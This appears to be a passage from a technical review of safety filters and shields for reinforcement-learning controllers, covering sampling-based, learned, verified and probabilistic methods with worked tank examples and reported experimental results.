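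The second test used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to guide cars through a junction without traffic lights, with 100 cases each for three, four and five cars. Without the filter, cars collided in 4, 12 and 15 cases. With the filter, there were no collisions, and it intervened in 8%, 21% and 38% of cases. These percentages appear to count whole cases with at least one override, not individual steps. Since the filter must have acted in every case that would have ended in a collision, it also acted in 4, 9 and 23 cases that would have ended safely. The 23 cases with five cars are more than a quarter of the 85 that would have ended safely.

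The filter's model seems to have matched the simulated cars exactly, so the lack of collisions follows from the proof. A trial on real cars would also test whether the model is accurate.

### Sampling models of the plant

Engineers often know a plant's behaviour only approximately. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from a group at ETH Zurich, deals with this by sampling a set of plausible models and requiring a single policy to satisfy the constraint in all of them.

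Suppose engineers know only that the tank's valve takes between 1.5 and 3 minutes to close. They draw five closing times of 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 minutes. At full inflow, the level rises by 2 cm for every minute of closing time, so a policy that is safe in all five models must start closing the valve by the time the level reaches 19.944 m. If the real valve takes 2.9 minutes, the tank overflows by 2 mm. The policy therefore needs a margin that covers the gap between the real plant and the nearest sampled model. With more samples, this gap is usually smaller, so the policy needs a smaller margin.

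The ETH algorithm does this for a plant whose whole response is uncertain. It represents the plant by a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action, with less uncertainty near existing measurements. A program can draw complete functions from a Gaussian process, and each one is a possible version of the plant. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward in the average model, subject to

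expected total cost in model m ≤ d − Δ, for every model m = 1, …, M

where d is the budget and Δ the margin. It runs this policy on the real system for one episode, updates the Gaussian process with the new measurements, and trims the sampled models so that they stay within the range the data still allow. Then it searches again.

A cautious policy might never visit the states that would provide new information. The algorithm therefore also requires each policy to encounter at least a set amount of model uncertainty in the states it visits. Exploration stops when no policy that meets the safety constraint can do this, because the model's uncertainty about safely reachable behaviour is then low enough.

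### How many models the theory requires

The proof needs at least one sampled model to lie close to the real plant. For a system with v state variables, a sufficient number of models is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−v × (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

This is the same calculation that gave 350 sequences. p is a lower limit on the chance that one random model lies within a distance ζ of the real plant for every state and action, and δ is the acceptable chance that none of the sampled models does. B limits how large and how rough the difference between the plant and the engineers' initial model can be. The function φ grows as ζ shrinks, because a random function is less likely to stay inside a narrower band.

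The bound adapts one by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. They start with the probability that a random function stays within ζ of the average model, which is exp(−φ(ζ)). Requiring the function to stay close to the real plant instead multiplies this probability by at least exp(−B²/2). With several state variables, a sampled model has to be close in all of them, so the probabilities multiply.

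The multiplication makes the bound very large for all but the smallest systems. If B²/2 + φ(ζ) is 5, as an illustration, and the chance of failure is 1%, the bound requires 682 models for one state variable and about 2.2 billion for four. A larger ζ reduces the number of models but requires a wider margin Δ, which grows in proportion to ζ and with the square of the episode's length.

In return, the ETH theorem makes a weaker assumption than the scenario approach, which would require the real plant to be a random draw from the same distribution as the samples. A plant is a fixed object, and engineers rarely have grounds for that assumption. The theorem requires only that the difference between the plant and the initial model be smooth, with a known limit B, but that limit can be hard to justify too. Shields based on a learned plant model depend on similar assumptions.

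The safety theorem also assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. It further assumes that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model that is plausible at the start. Without such a policy, the algorithm would have no safe way to collect its first data. If all the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget.

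This guarantee covers only the expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget. The small probability δ separately accounts for the chance that the algorithm drew an unlucky set of models or was given misleading data.

### What the experiments used

The experiments used 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. The number 30 was chosen to match the computation used by an earlier method, and did not come from the bound. The theorem doesn't cover the main Gaussian-process experiments, because they drew a new random response at every simulated step instead of keeping each model fixed for a whole run. It doesn't apply to the neural networks either. The results are therefore evidence that the idea works in practice with a few models, but they don't test the guarantee.

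Two experiments used standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. On both, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. The neural-network version was run 25 times on each of five harder tasks, including ones with a simulated humanoid and a four-legged robot. It started from data collected in advance and also stayed within the limit, while a comparable method with no safety constraint exceeded it on some tasks. On the cart task, using more than five networks left a larger safety margin but slightly reduced the reward.

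The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a point behind a row of tyres. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 measurements on the real car. Learning then continued for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. The car improved on its initial policy and kept the energy lost in collisions within a set limit, which deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

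This method does all its checking during training. The policy then runs without a filter, which suits a fast machine like the car, but nothing stops an individual bad action. Training also has to simulate every candidate policy in all M models. That is manageable if the constraint is a simple function of the predicted state. If each simulated step needed the full 0.59-second check of the grid, a million steps in each of 30 models would take 205 days.

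If limits must hold at every step, the controller must also use the sampled models during operation. Prajapat and colleagues use a form of model predictive control that looks for a sequence of actions that is safe in all the sampled models, and discards models that new measurements contradict. They prove that with high probability the real system stays within its limits at all times, provided that the disturbances are bounded and the system responds smoothly. The method requires an optimisation over all the models at every step. A sampling filter that tested 757 sequences of 20 steps in each of 30 models would simulate 454,200 steps per decision.

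## Learned safety filters

A sampling filter repeats its simulations at every decision. A learned filter does most of its computation once, when a neural network is fitted to results from the full check. For the 59-line grid, labeling 100,000 actions takes 16 hours of checking. Running the full check on twenty candidates at every step would take the same 16 hours for only 5,000 steps of the agent's training, and a training run may have a million. Once fitted, the network typically returns a result in under a millisecond.

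The drawback is that the network is sometimes wrong, and the consequences depend on which part of the filter it replaces. Its errors can affect the plant if it estimates how safe an action is or produces the corrected action directly. When it instead proposes a backup plan that a simulation then checks, a bad proposal does no harm as long as the simulation is accurate.

### The worst margin still to come

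The network has to predict an action's consequences over the whole future, not only whether the next step breaks a limit, because an overflow can be certain long before the level reaches 20 m.

The *margin* m(s) is the distance from state s to the limit, and it is negative when the system is past the limit. For the tank, the margin is 20 m minus the level. The *safety value* Q(s, a) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. If Q(s, a) is zero or more, the controller can still respect the limit forever after taking action a.

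Working this out directly would mean searching through every possible future. A recursion avoids the search. The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is lower. If action a leads to state s′, then

Q(s, a) = min{ m(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The maximum is used because the controller will also choose the safest action at the next step. For the tank at 19.94 m with full inflow, shutting the valve immediately has a value of 2 cm, while continuing at full rate for another minute has a value of −2 cm, even though the level stays below 20 m throughout that minute.

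Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a similar recursion in which rewards add up, so much the same algorithms can learn Q from recorded steps without a model of the plant. Training repeatedly moves the network's estimate for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of the equation. If a negative margin was recorded during an overflow, training first lowers the values of the actions just before it, then those of earlier actions, back to the one that made the overflow unavoidable.

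The equation also has false solutions. If the network gives −100 m for every state and action, the right-hand side is −100 m everywhere too, because no real margin is that low. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, removes them:

target = (1 − γ) × m(s) + γ × min{ m(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train the safety value in *FAITH* this way and note that the discounted solution can differ from the true one. This error can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable violation n steps ahead, when it drops to −1 and stays there. The discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, any violation 69 or more steps away gets a positive value, and a filter that relies on this value will allow the action. Slow hazards need a discount factor closer to 1, which usually slows learning.

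### Setting the threshold

If the safety value were exact, the filter would pass every action that scores at least zero. A learned value has errors, so designers usually require a score above zero.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the threshold may have to move. Its version of the value adds up a small reward for every safe step, and the reward is larger when the system is further from the limit. The penalty for entering the unsafe region grows with time so that discounting doesn't shrink it. In theory, the value is positive wherever the system can stay safe and negative where it can't, so the threshold is zero. When a proposed action scores at or below the threshold, the filter substitutes the highest-scoring action.

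They tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical. The filter learned in a simulator built from recorded movements, and the simulator's typical error was about 15°, half the limit. On the real limb, they had to raise the threshold from 0 to 90. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the highest possible value is 100. The limb then stayed within its limits, but the filter was very conservative.

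In a simulation of a car driving around a central obstacle, the policy trained alongside the filter had no violations at a threshold of 67. Its average reward was 7, compared with 46 for an unfiltered policy that almost never finished an episode safely. The same filter also kept a random policy safe in every test episode, but one other trained policy still had violations in 1.2% of episodes.

Designers can find the threshold by trial, as here, or statistically from held-out cases, as in conformal calibration. Either way, a single threshold works best when the network is slightly too optimistic everywhere. If the network is badly wrong in one rarely visited region, a threshold high enough to cover that region may block almost every action elsewhere.

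### Learning the corrected action

A threshold determines which actions are acceptable, but the filter still has to choose a replacement for an unacceptable one. Substituting the safest action often changes the original more than necessary. For example, the tank's filter would close the valve completely when slightly reducing the inflow would be enough. Projection instead picks the acceptable action closest to the original, but when the constraint is a neural network, this requires a search at every step.

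FAITH trains a second network to do the projection. The network receives the state and the proposed action a′ and outputs a correction Δ:

executed action = a′ + Δ(s, a′), cut off at the actuators' limits

Engineers call a network that outputs a change to its input a *residual network*. This one starts with corrections close to zero, so at first it passes nearly everything. With the sign convention used here, training minimises

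‖executed action − a′‖² + λ × max(0, δ − Q(s, executed action))

The first term penalises changes to the proposed action. The second is zero if the executed action's safety value is at least δ, a small safety margin, and grows as the value falls further below δ. If the proposed action already meets this margin, the ideal correction is zero. The weight λ increases during training, so avoiding violations gradually takes priority over staying close to the proposal.

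The loss also covers states where no action is acceptable and an ordinary projection has no solution. In these states the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ pushes the network towards the action with the least severe predicted violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the safety value of the loss's exact minimiser is within D²/λ of the best available, where D is the largest distance between two permitted actions. They say the result holds for the trained network only "up to learning errors".

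The bound applies only to the predicted safety value, so if Q misestimates an action's safety, the filter can cause a violation even when it minimises the loss perfectly. A policy that trains behind the filter may also learn to exploit such errors.

In one test of FAITH, a point mass must stay within a range even though the reward encourages it to leave, and the best possible controller is known. FAITH had no violations from starting states where safety was possible, and its total reward was −220.6, compared with the optimum of −219.4. The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, walking near zones it must not enter. Without a filter, 80.4% of runs were safe. With FAITH, all but two of 4,096 runs were safe, and the robot kept 97% of the reward. A barrier function based on a simplified model of the robot was just as safe at its more cautious settings, but the robot received less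 reward.

In a harder version, a push at the start of each run often made a violation difficult or impossible to avoid. FAITH kept the robot out of the protected zones in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier function, a difference small enough to be chance. FAITH's reward was about 30% lower, partly because the robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected zone. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid but reported no failure statistics.

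The method depends heavily on its settings. When λ stopped at a quarter of its usual final value, the share of safe runs in the point-mass test fell from 100% to almost zero. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the correction network with a search over 1,025 random actions that used the same safety value. The search took 18 times as long. On a car task, 96.9% of runs were safe with the search, compared with 100% with the network, though the policy had been trained with the network.

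### Projection by autoencoder

Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, learn a correction from labelled examples, without a safety value. An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns its input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that turns the code back into the input. They train the pair so that safe actions get codes inside a ball of radius 0.5 and unsafe actions get codes outside it. To correct an action, the program encodes it together with the state, moves the code to the nearest point of the ball, and decodes the result. Finding that point takes one line of arithmetic, even if the safe set has an awkward shape. They also train a third network to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, and use it during training to penalise codes inside the ball that decode to unsafe actions.

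In an optimisation test whose safe set was two separate crescents, the basic version gave acceptable answers 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the objective. A version with two decoders reached 100%. Both took about half a millisecond. An iterative method that works on the constraint itself took around 4 milliseconds and succeeded 98% to 99% of the time.

The results in reinforcement learning are weaker. On a navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, the filtered policy averaged 24 violations per 1,000-step episode. An unfiltered policy averaged 167, and the better of two standard methods that penalise violations averaged 54. But the filtered policy's average reward was −1.1, against 2.2 for the better penalty method and 13.3 without any constraint. An autoencoder passes every action through its decoder, including those that need no correction, so imperfect reconstruction may account for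 some of the lost reward.

The labels are a more basic problem. Chzhen and Donti count an action as safe if it causes no immediate violation, so another minute of full inflow at 19.94 m counts as safe. Labels from a full check that looks further ahead would fix this, and the same networks could learn from them. More training data with the current labels would not help. FAITH's safety value already accounts for later violations, but it requires a numerical margin, while the autoencoder can work with yes-or-no answers.

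### Proposing a plan and checking it

Safe Seq-AMPC puts a check between the network and the plant. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, designed it as a fast substitute for model predictive control, which solves an optimisation over the next several steps at every decision. The controller holds a stored backup plan and does the following at each step:

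1. The network proposes a complete plan for the next 10 or 20 steps.
2. The program simulates the plan once. Every step must respect the limits, and the plan must end in a terminal set.
3. The program also compares the plan's cost with the backup's. The cost here measures control effort and distance from the target.
4. If the plan passes both tests, the controller applies its first action and stores the rest as the new backup, with one action from the terminal set's trusted controller added at the end. Otherwise it follows the old backup, as the sampling filter does.

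The safety argument is the same as for the predictive and sampling filters, and it holds no matter how bad the network is. It requires an exact model and an initial safe plan. In the experiments, a conventional solver provided this plan.

Clement and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm reaching into a shelf. The networks broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the check and in none with it. In these nominal tests, the model matched the simulated plant exactly, so the proof already implied that there would be no violations, and the speed results are more informative. A decision took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds on average, compared with 12 to 35 milliseconds for the solver. The solver's times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 270 milliseconds on the robot arm.

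The first version of the check required a new plan's cost to be no higher than the backup's. Only 35.7% of the network's plans passed on the vehicle and 4.4% on the arm, although most of the rejected plans were safe. Near the target, both plans' costs were close to zero, so a tiny difference was enough for a rejection. Clement and colleagues therefore allowed the new plan's cost to exceed the backup's by a small amount, capped at 0.01 and at 90% of the cost of the preceding step. The pass rates rose to 98.3% on the vehicle and 97.1% on the arm. The total cost still falls at every step, so the system still converges on its target.

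The network was useful when the solver's first plan was poor. In tests with a deliberately sluggish first plan, following that plan gave a cost 11% to 71% higher than the solver's, while replanning with the network gave a cost 0.1% to 5.3% higher. When the first plan was good, a controller that followed it to the end and then switched to the terminal controller did nearly as well as using the solver throughout, and on the arm it slightly beat the network.

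Safe Seq-AMPC is a complete controller, but designers could adapt it to filter the actions of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They would require each plan to begin with the policy's action and use the network to generate the remaining actions.

### When checking costs less than finding

A plan for the robot arm has seven inputs at each of 20 steps, or 140 numbers. A solver adjusts them all together and recalculates the trajectory up to 200 times in these tests. Checking a finished plan takes one 20-step simulation. With the 0.59-second grid check at every step, that would take 11.8 seconds, while checking the sampling filter's 757 sequences would take two and a half hours.

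This does not make checking a single step any faster, and that check may already be too slow. On the 9,241-bus European model, checking a 20-step plan would take about half an hour, as long as checking twenty single actions, but the controller has only five minutes.

Some checks also involve a search. A faithful check of the N−1 criterion, for example, has to look for a remedy whenever an outage causes a violation. Uncertainty about the plant also adds a search, because a plan then has to work under the worst disturbance, and finding that disturbance can be as hard as finding a plan. If the only check is a laboratory measurement, there is no rollout to run.

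A failed check shows only that one plan is unsafe; another plan may be safe. With a poor network, the controller falls back on its old plan more often than it needs to.

### Filters built for verification

Engineers can try to prove once, before operation, that a learned filter is safe, instead of checking each output. The proof has to cover every state and every proposed action, which is hard to do for an ordinary neural network.

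Yin and colleagues write the filter as a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A predictive safety filter for a linear system already has this form, but they use reinforcement learning to choose the coefficients of the constraints, so training requires no explicit model. The program is small, with 4 variables and 30 constraints, and the filter runs only ten solver iterations at each step.

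The certificate comes from searching all states in a chosen safe region and all possible proposals for the combination that takes the system furthest out of the region in one step. If the system stays inside even in that case, it can never leave. The theorem assumes a known linear model, although the training did not. It also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, which may not happen within ten rounds. Finding the worst case is itself a hard optimisation problem, for which Yin and colleagues suggest a conservative approximation.

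In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the filter had no violations even with the most heavily disturbed proposals. An ordinary network trained for the same job violated constraints in up to 9.6% of steps, and the conventional predictive filter's solver failed in the hardest tests. But so far, the evidence that the filter is safe is limited to test results. Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any of their three test systems, and the theorem wouldn't apply to the cart simulation anyway because it is nonlinear.

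Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a network that assigns a safety value to each state under a fixed backup controller. They complete their proofs, which show that every state the network rates as safe respects the constraint, and that the backup controller leads from every such state to another state rated as safe.

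Training alternates between finding counterexamples and correcting the network. An older method follows gradients to individual counterexamples and can miss whole regions where the conditions fail. The new method tests random states, fits decision trees to the results to map these regions, and draws new training examples from them. When the search finds no more counterexamples, an exact solver examines the entire state space and either proves that the conditions hold or returns another counterexample.

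For a simulated arm with six state variables, the certified set covered 70% of the states from which the backup controller is safe, compared with 49% for the older method. The average proof time fell from over two hours to 29 minutes. For the cart and pole, both methods certified only about 45% of the safe states, so a filter based on either would treat more than half of them as unsafe. These networks had only two layers of 32 units, and larger networks are generally harder to verify.

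The proof also relies on approximations, because the procedure trains networks to imitate the plant's response and the constraint function, then verifies the filter against those networks. If the constraint is a simulation that takes a lot of compute, the proof doesn't cover any error in the network that imitates it.

In a driving simulation with delayed steering, a model car collided in all five runs without the filter, in four with the backup controller alone, and in none with the filter, which intervened 58% of the time. The filter also braked when the predicted state left the certified set, which the safety proof does not cover. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, though the filter also worked on a physical model car with six obstacles.

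### Learning the model as well

Most of these filters need either a model or a simulator in which violations do no damage. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which starts with only some recorded data and a definition of failure. It trains a group of networks to predict the plant's next state. Where their predictions are uncertain, for instance because the networks disagree, there is probably too little data to trust them.

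The filter is trained entirely in simulated runs of this learned model. A run ends with a penalty if it reaches a failure or a region where the model is too uncertain. The control policy then runs on the real system, with its actions passing through the filter, and collects new measurements. These make the model more certain, so the next filter can permit more actions.

At each state, the filter outputs a flat boundary that separates allowed actions from forbidden ones, so projection is a simple calculation. For a cart pushed left or right by a single force, the boundary is a cut-off value. Training includes a small penalty for forbidding too much. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter was still safe but the controller performed worse.

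On a cart-and-pole task and a simulated two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, and at most one failure on the cart task. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, it performed about as well as a standard safe learning method but stopped improving, and the region where the model's uncertainty was low grew much less. The comparison starts after the initial data is collected, so it doesn't show how to collect that data safely. Networks trained on the same data can also make similar wrong predictions.

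### Building the filter into the policy

A controller would not need a safety filter during operation if its policy could learn to act as the filter would. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) try this with teams of robots in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. Their filter solves one optimisation problem for the whole team, with a constraint for every pair of robots. For 20 robots, it has 190 pairs to handle and takes 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available. The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size.

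Switching off the filter after training doesn't work. A policy trained by a standard algorithm with the filter on collided in 98.3% of episodes once it was switched off. The filter had hidden the consequences of the policy's mistakes and kept near-collisions out of the training data.

Gadipudi and colleagues create artificial states in which robots are close to an obstacle or each other and moving closer. They run the filter on these states and train the policy to imitate its outputs, a process called *distillation*. This step causes no collisions because no robot has to move. In 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots that sensed only their surroundings, the policies had no collisions. A policy trained with three robots also had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With 20 robots in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes had a collision. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, every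 drone reached its goal without contact.

For robots whose velocity the controller sets directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a small imitation error causes at most a small intrusion into the safety margin, and that intrusions don't accumulate over time. The bound on collision probability also requires the artificial states to cover the situations the policy will encounter. For robots with momentum, the theoretical error can use up most of the margin, so the evidence for safety comes from tests. If the policy runs without a filter, nothing corrects its mistakes.

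### What training still takes from the full check

Most of these experiments used constraints that take almost no time to evaluate, such as limits on a distance or an angle. The table shows the estimated computing time for training if every evaluation were the grid check, which takes 0.59 seconds.

| Method | What the full check must supply | Time on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| FAITH, Zhang and colleagues | The margin at every training step | 6.8 days per million steps |
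| Autoencoder, Chzhen and Donti | A safe or unsafe label for each example | 16 hours per 100,000 examples |
| Safe Seq-AMPC, Clement and colleagues | The margin at every step of each plan, and how it changes with the actions | 18 days for one pass through 130,000 plans of 20 steps |
| Learned quadratic program, Yin and colleagues | Whether each training step breaks a limit | 6.8 days per million steps |
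| Verified certificate, Clement and colleagues | Enough sampled margins to train a network that imitates the constraint | 16 hours per 100,000 samples |
| Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues | A failure test for every simulated state | 6.8 days per million states |
| Distillation, Gadipudi and colleagues | A corrected action for each artificial state | 14 days per 100,000 states, at twenty candidates each |

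The autoencoder's 16 hours of checking produce labels for the next step only. Generating 100,000 labels from 20-step rollouts would take two weeks. FAITH uses the recursion to account for later steps, and it can reuse stored steps many times without checking them again.

Safe Seq-AMPC trains without solved examples, but Clement and colleagues still used the solver to choose its starting states. They sampled 130,000 states and kept those for which the solver found a safe plan. At the solver's average speeds in the tests, checking them all would take 30 to 75 minutes on one processor core. Training also requires calculating how each margin changes with the action, so a simulator that returns only yes or no would not be enough.

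Dyna-SAuR has the opposite difficulty. Its learned model simulates runs quickly, but running a slow failure test on every simulated state would cancel the time saved. Designers would have to train another network to imitate the test, and that network's errors would also carry over to the filter.

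## Shields computed from a model

A program computes a shield from a model of the system and a formal statement of the constraint. It works through every state in the model and lists the actions permitted in each. A learned filter, by contrast, can misclassify situations that its training examples cover poorly. But someone has to write the model for a shield, and the list can become too long to be practical.

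### A shield for a small tank

Suppose a tank can hold three units of fuel. Its valve can be shut, half open or fully open, which lets in zero, one or two units a minute. At the start of each minute, the controller can leave the valve alone or move it one step. The four fuel levels (0 to 3) and three valve positions give 12 states in which the tank has not overflowed.

Engineers write the constraint in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of states:

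G (level ≤ 3)

G stands for "globally" and means that the condition holds at every step. The notation can also express deadlines. For the Atari game Seaquest, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. To handle a deadline, the program adds a counter to the state. The counter for this rule has 31 possible values, so the combined model can be up to 31 times larger.

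The program then works backwards from the overflow:

1. It marks every overflowed state as unsafe.
2. It marks a state as dangerous if every available action leads to an unsafe or dangerous state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more dangerous states.

The tank has one dangerous state, level 3 with the valve fully open. Even if the controller starts to close the valve, it will be half open for the next minute and one more unit will arrive. The other 11 states form the safe set, and the shield allows any action that leads to one of them.

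| Level | Valve shut | Valve half open | Valve fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | leave, open | close, leave, open | close, leave |
| 1 | leave, open | close, leave | close |
| 2 | leave, open | close, leave | close |
| 3 | leave | close | none |

If the tank is at level 1 and the valve is fully open, leaving the valve unchanged would raise the tank to level 3. That level is within the limit, but the shield blocks the action because an overflow would then be unavoidable.

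Most systems also face events that the controller can't influence, such as wind or other vehicles. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), treats these as moves by an opponent. An action is safe only if the controller can stay safe whatever the opponent does. In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivered packages using a shield designed on the assumption that a second drone was trying to ram it. The shielded drone had no collisions during training and learned the task much faster than an unshielded one.

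### Masking and replacement

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. *Masking* removes blocked actions beforehand, so the policy can choose only permitted ones. With *replacement*, the policy chooses freely, and the shield substitutes another action if the choice is blocked.

Suppose the tank is at level 1 with the valve half open, and the policy would open the valve 70% of the time, leave it alone 20% and close it 10%. Masking removes the option to open and rescales the other two probabilities, so the policy leaves the valve alone 67% of the time and closes it 33%. If the shield instead replaces "open" with the nearest permitted action, the valve stays where it is 90% of the time and closes 10%.

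Masking produces the same probabilities as rejection sampling without the repeated draws, but the learning algorithm has to accept a mask and the shield must check every action in advance. Unless the answers are already in a table, running the full check on all 119 switching actions of the 36-bus grid takes 70 seconds, while replacement takes 0.59 seconds when the proposed action passes. Replacement also works with any learning algorithm, although the training program should credit the reward to the action the system executed.

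### Allowing a small risk

The worst-case view can make a shield useless. Suppose the tank's valve sometimes sticks for a minute when the controller tries to close it. A worst-case shield has to allow for the valve sticking on every attempt, so any opening could lead to an overflow. The shield would therefore keep the valve shut, and the tank would never fill.

A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. The risk is the probability of a violation if the controller takes the action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

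risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of risk(s′, a′)

The sum goes over the possible next states s′, and an overflowed state has a risk of 1. If the valve sticks in one out of ten attempts to close it, the risks with the valve half open are:

| Level | Risk if closing | Risk if leaving | Allowed at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | both |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | both |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | closing |
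| 3 | 10% | 100% | neither |

At every level, opening the valve further is riskier than the threshold allows. At level 3, no action is within the threshold. The software from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) then allows only the least risky action, which here is to close the valve.

Tempestpy is a Python library that adds shields to standard training programs. Before it, users had to connect the shield to their training code by hand. The user supplies a model, a constraint, a threshold and a function that translates observations into states of the model. For some simple grid worlds, the software also generates the model. In one of these, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile tilts. Agents shielded with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% rarely fell in and earned a high reward early in training.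 An unshielded agent also learned the task reasonably well, but it kept falling in.

A risk threshold above zero sometimes works better than a threshold of zero. In a test in the review by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course near a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or a zero-risk shield, which forced a long detour around the building.

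### A limit on the risk of a whole run

With a 5% threshold, the total risk can still exceed 5%. The calculation assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible after the current step, but the policy can take another risk at the next one.

The review illustrates this with a four-step task in which one action is always safe and the other fails with probability 10%. A threshold of 10% permits the risky action at every step, because the controller could always take the safe action from then on. A policy that always takes the risky action fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

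Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a risk budget to the state. When the controller acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, can't exceed the current budget, and a failed state counts as 1. In the four-step task, taking the risky action with budget b leaves a budget b′ if the action succeeds, where

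0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b′ ≤ b

If b is 0.1, b′ is zero, so the controller can take the risky action once and must then play safe. If b is 0.19, it can take the action twice. The paper proves that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays within the initial budget, both during and after training.

The proof requires risk estimates that are never too low. The usual algorithm starts with a risk of zero for every state that is not yet unsafe and raises the estimates in rounds, so stopping early makes some states look safer than they are. For the tank at level 2 with the valve half open, the estimate is zero after one round and 1% after two. Hamel-De le Court et al. therefore use an algorithm that also computes an upper bound on the risk, and build the shield from that bound.

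The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 safety-relevant states, 1,000-step episodes and a 1% limit on the chance of being caught by the ghost. The agent stayed within its limit throughout training, as it did on the smaller tasks. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on two tasks where the direct route was too dangerous.

Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler scheme that divides the total allowed risk among the steps. For example, a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps could allow 0.001% per step. An equal division is usually too cautious, so in practice their program tracks the remaining allowance and deducts only each action's immediate risk. On four tasks with known models, this earned more reward than the budget shield, whose extra choices make learning harder. Each method's measured safety rate fell slightly below its target on one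 task, at 95.1% against 96% for the simpler scheme and 98.5% against 99% for the budget shield. Both shortfalls are within the reported uncertainty, so they don't contradict the proofs.

### The size of the table

Looking up an action in a finished table takes almost no time, but the table grows as fast as the grids in reachability analysis. A table with 100 cells in each of six dimensions has 10¹² entries, which fill a terabyte at one byte each. If every entry needed the 0.59-second power-grid check, computing the table would take about 19,000 years. A power grid whose 59 lines can each be on or off has about 6 × 10¹⁷ configurations, even without counting different loads.

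Designers can shrink the model by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins, each of which would double the number of states. The 2025 review reports shields for models with billions of states, but adds that real applications may need far more. The algorithms behind tempestpy store every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts them to small state spaces. Verification-guided shielding reduces computation at runtime by activating the shield only in regions where the policy has not been proven safe.

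### Computing the shield between decisions

A controller will never visit most of the states in a large table, so *online shielding* analyses only the states it could reach soon. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a service robot in a factory where some corridors are too narrow for two robots. The robot chooses a direction only at junctions. While it drives along a corridor, a program works out where the other robots might be when it arrives and how risky each exit would be. At the junction, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

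In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Whenever the other snake chose a direction, the program could repeat the analysis with fewer possibilities. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in every case. At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest case took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest cases took minutes. Computing a shield in advance for a similar problem had taken about six hours, even though it looked only ten steps ahead.

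With a 15-step shield horizon, a simple learning agent lost no training games to collisions. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still active, while an agent trained and run without a shield won 54.

The analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so the system needs a safe way to wait. Stopping at a junction works for a robot, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. If the horizon is too short, the controller may reach a state where every option is dangerous, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

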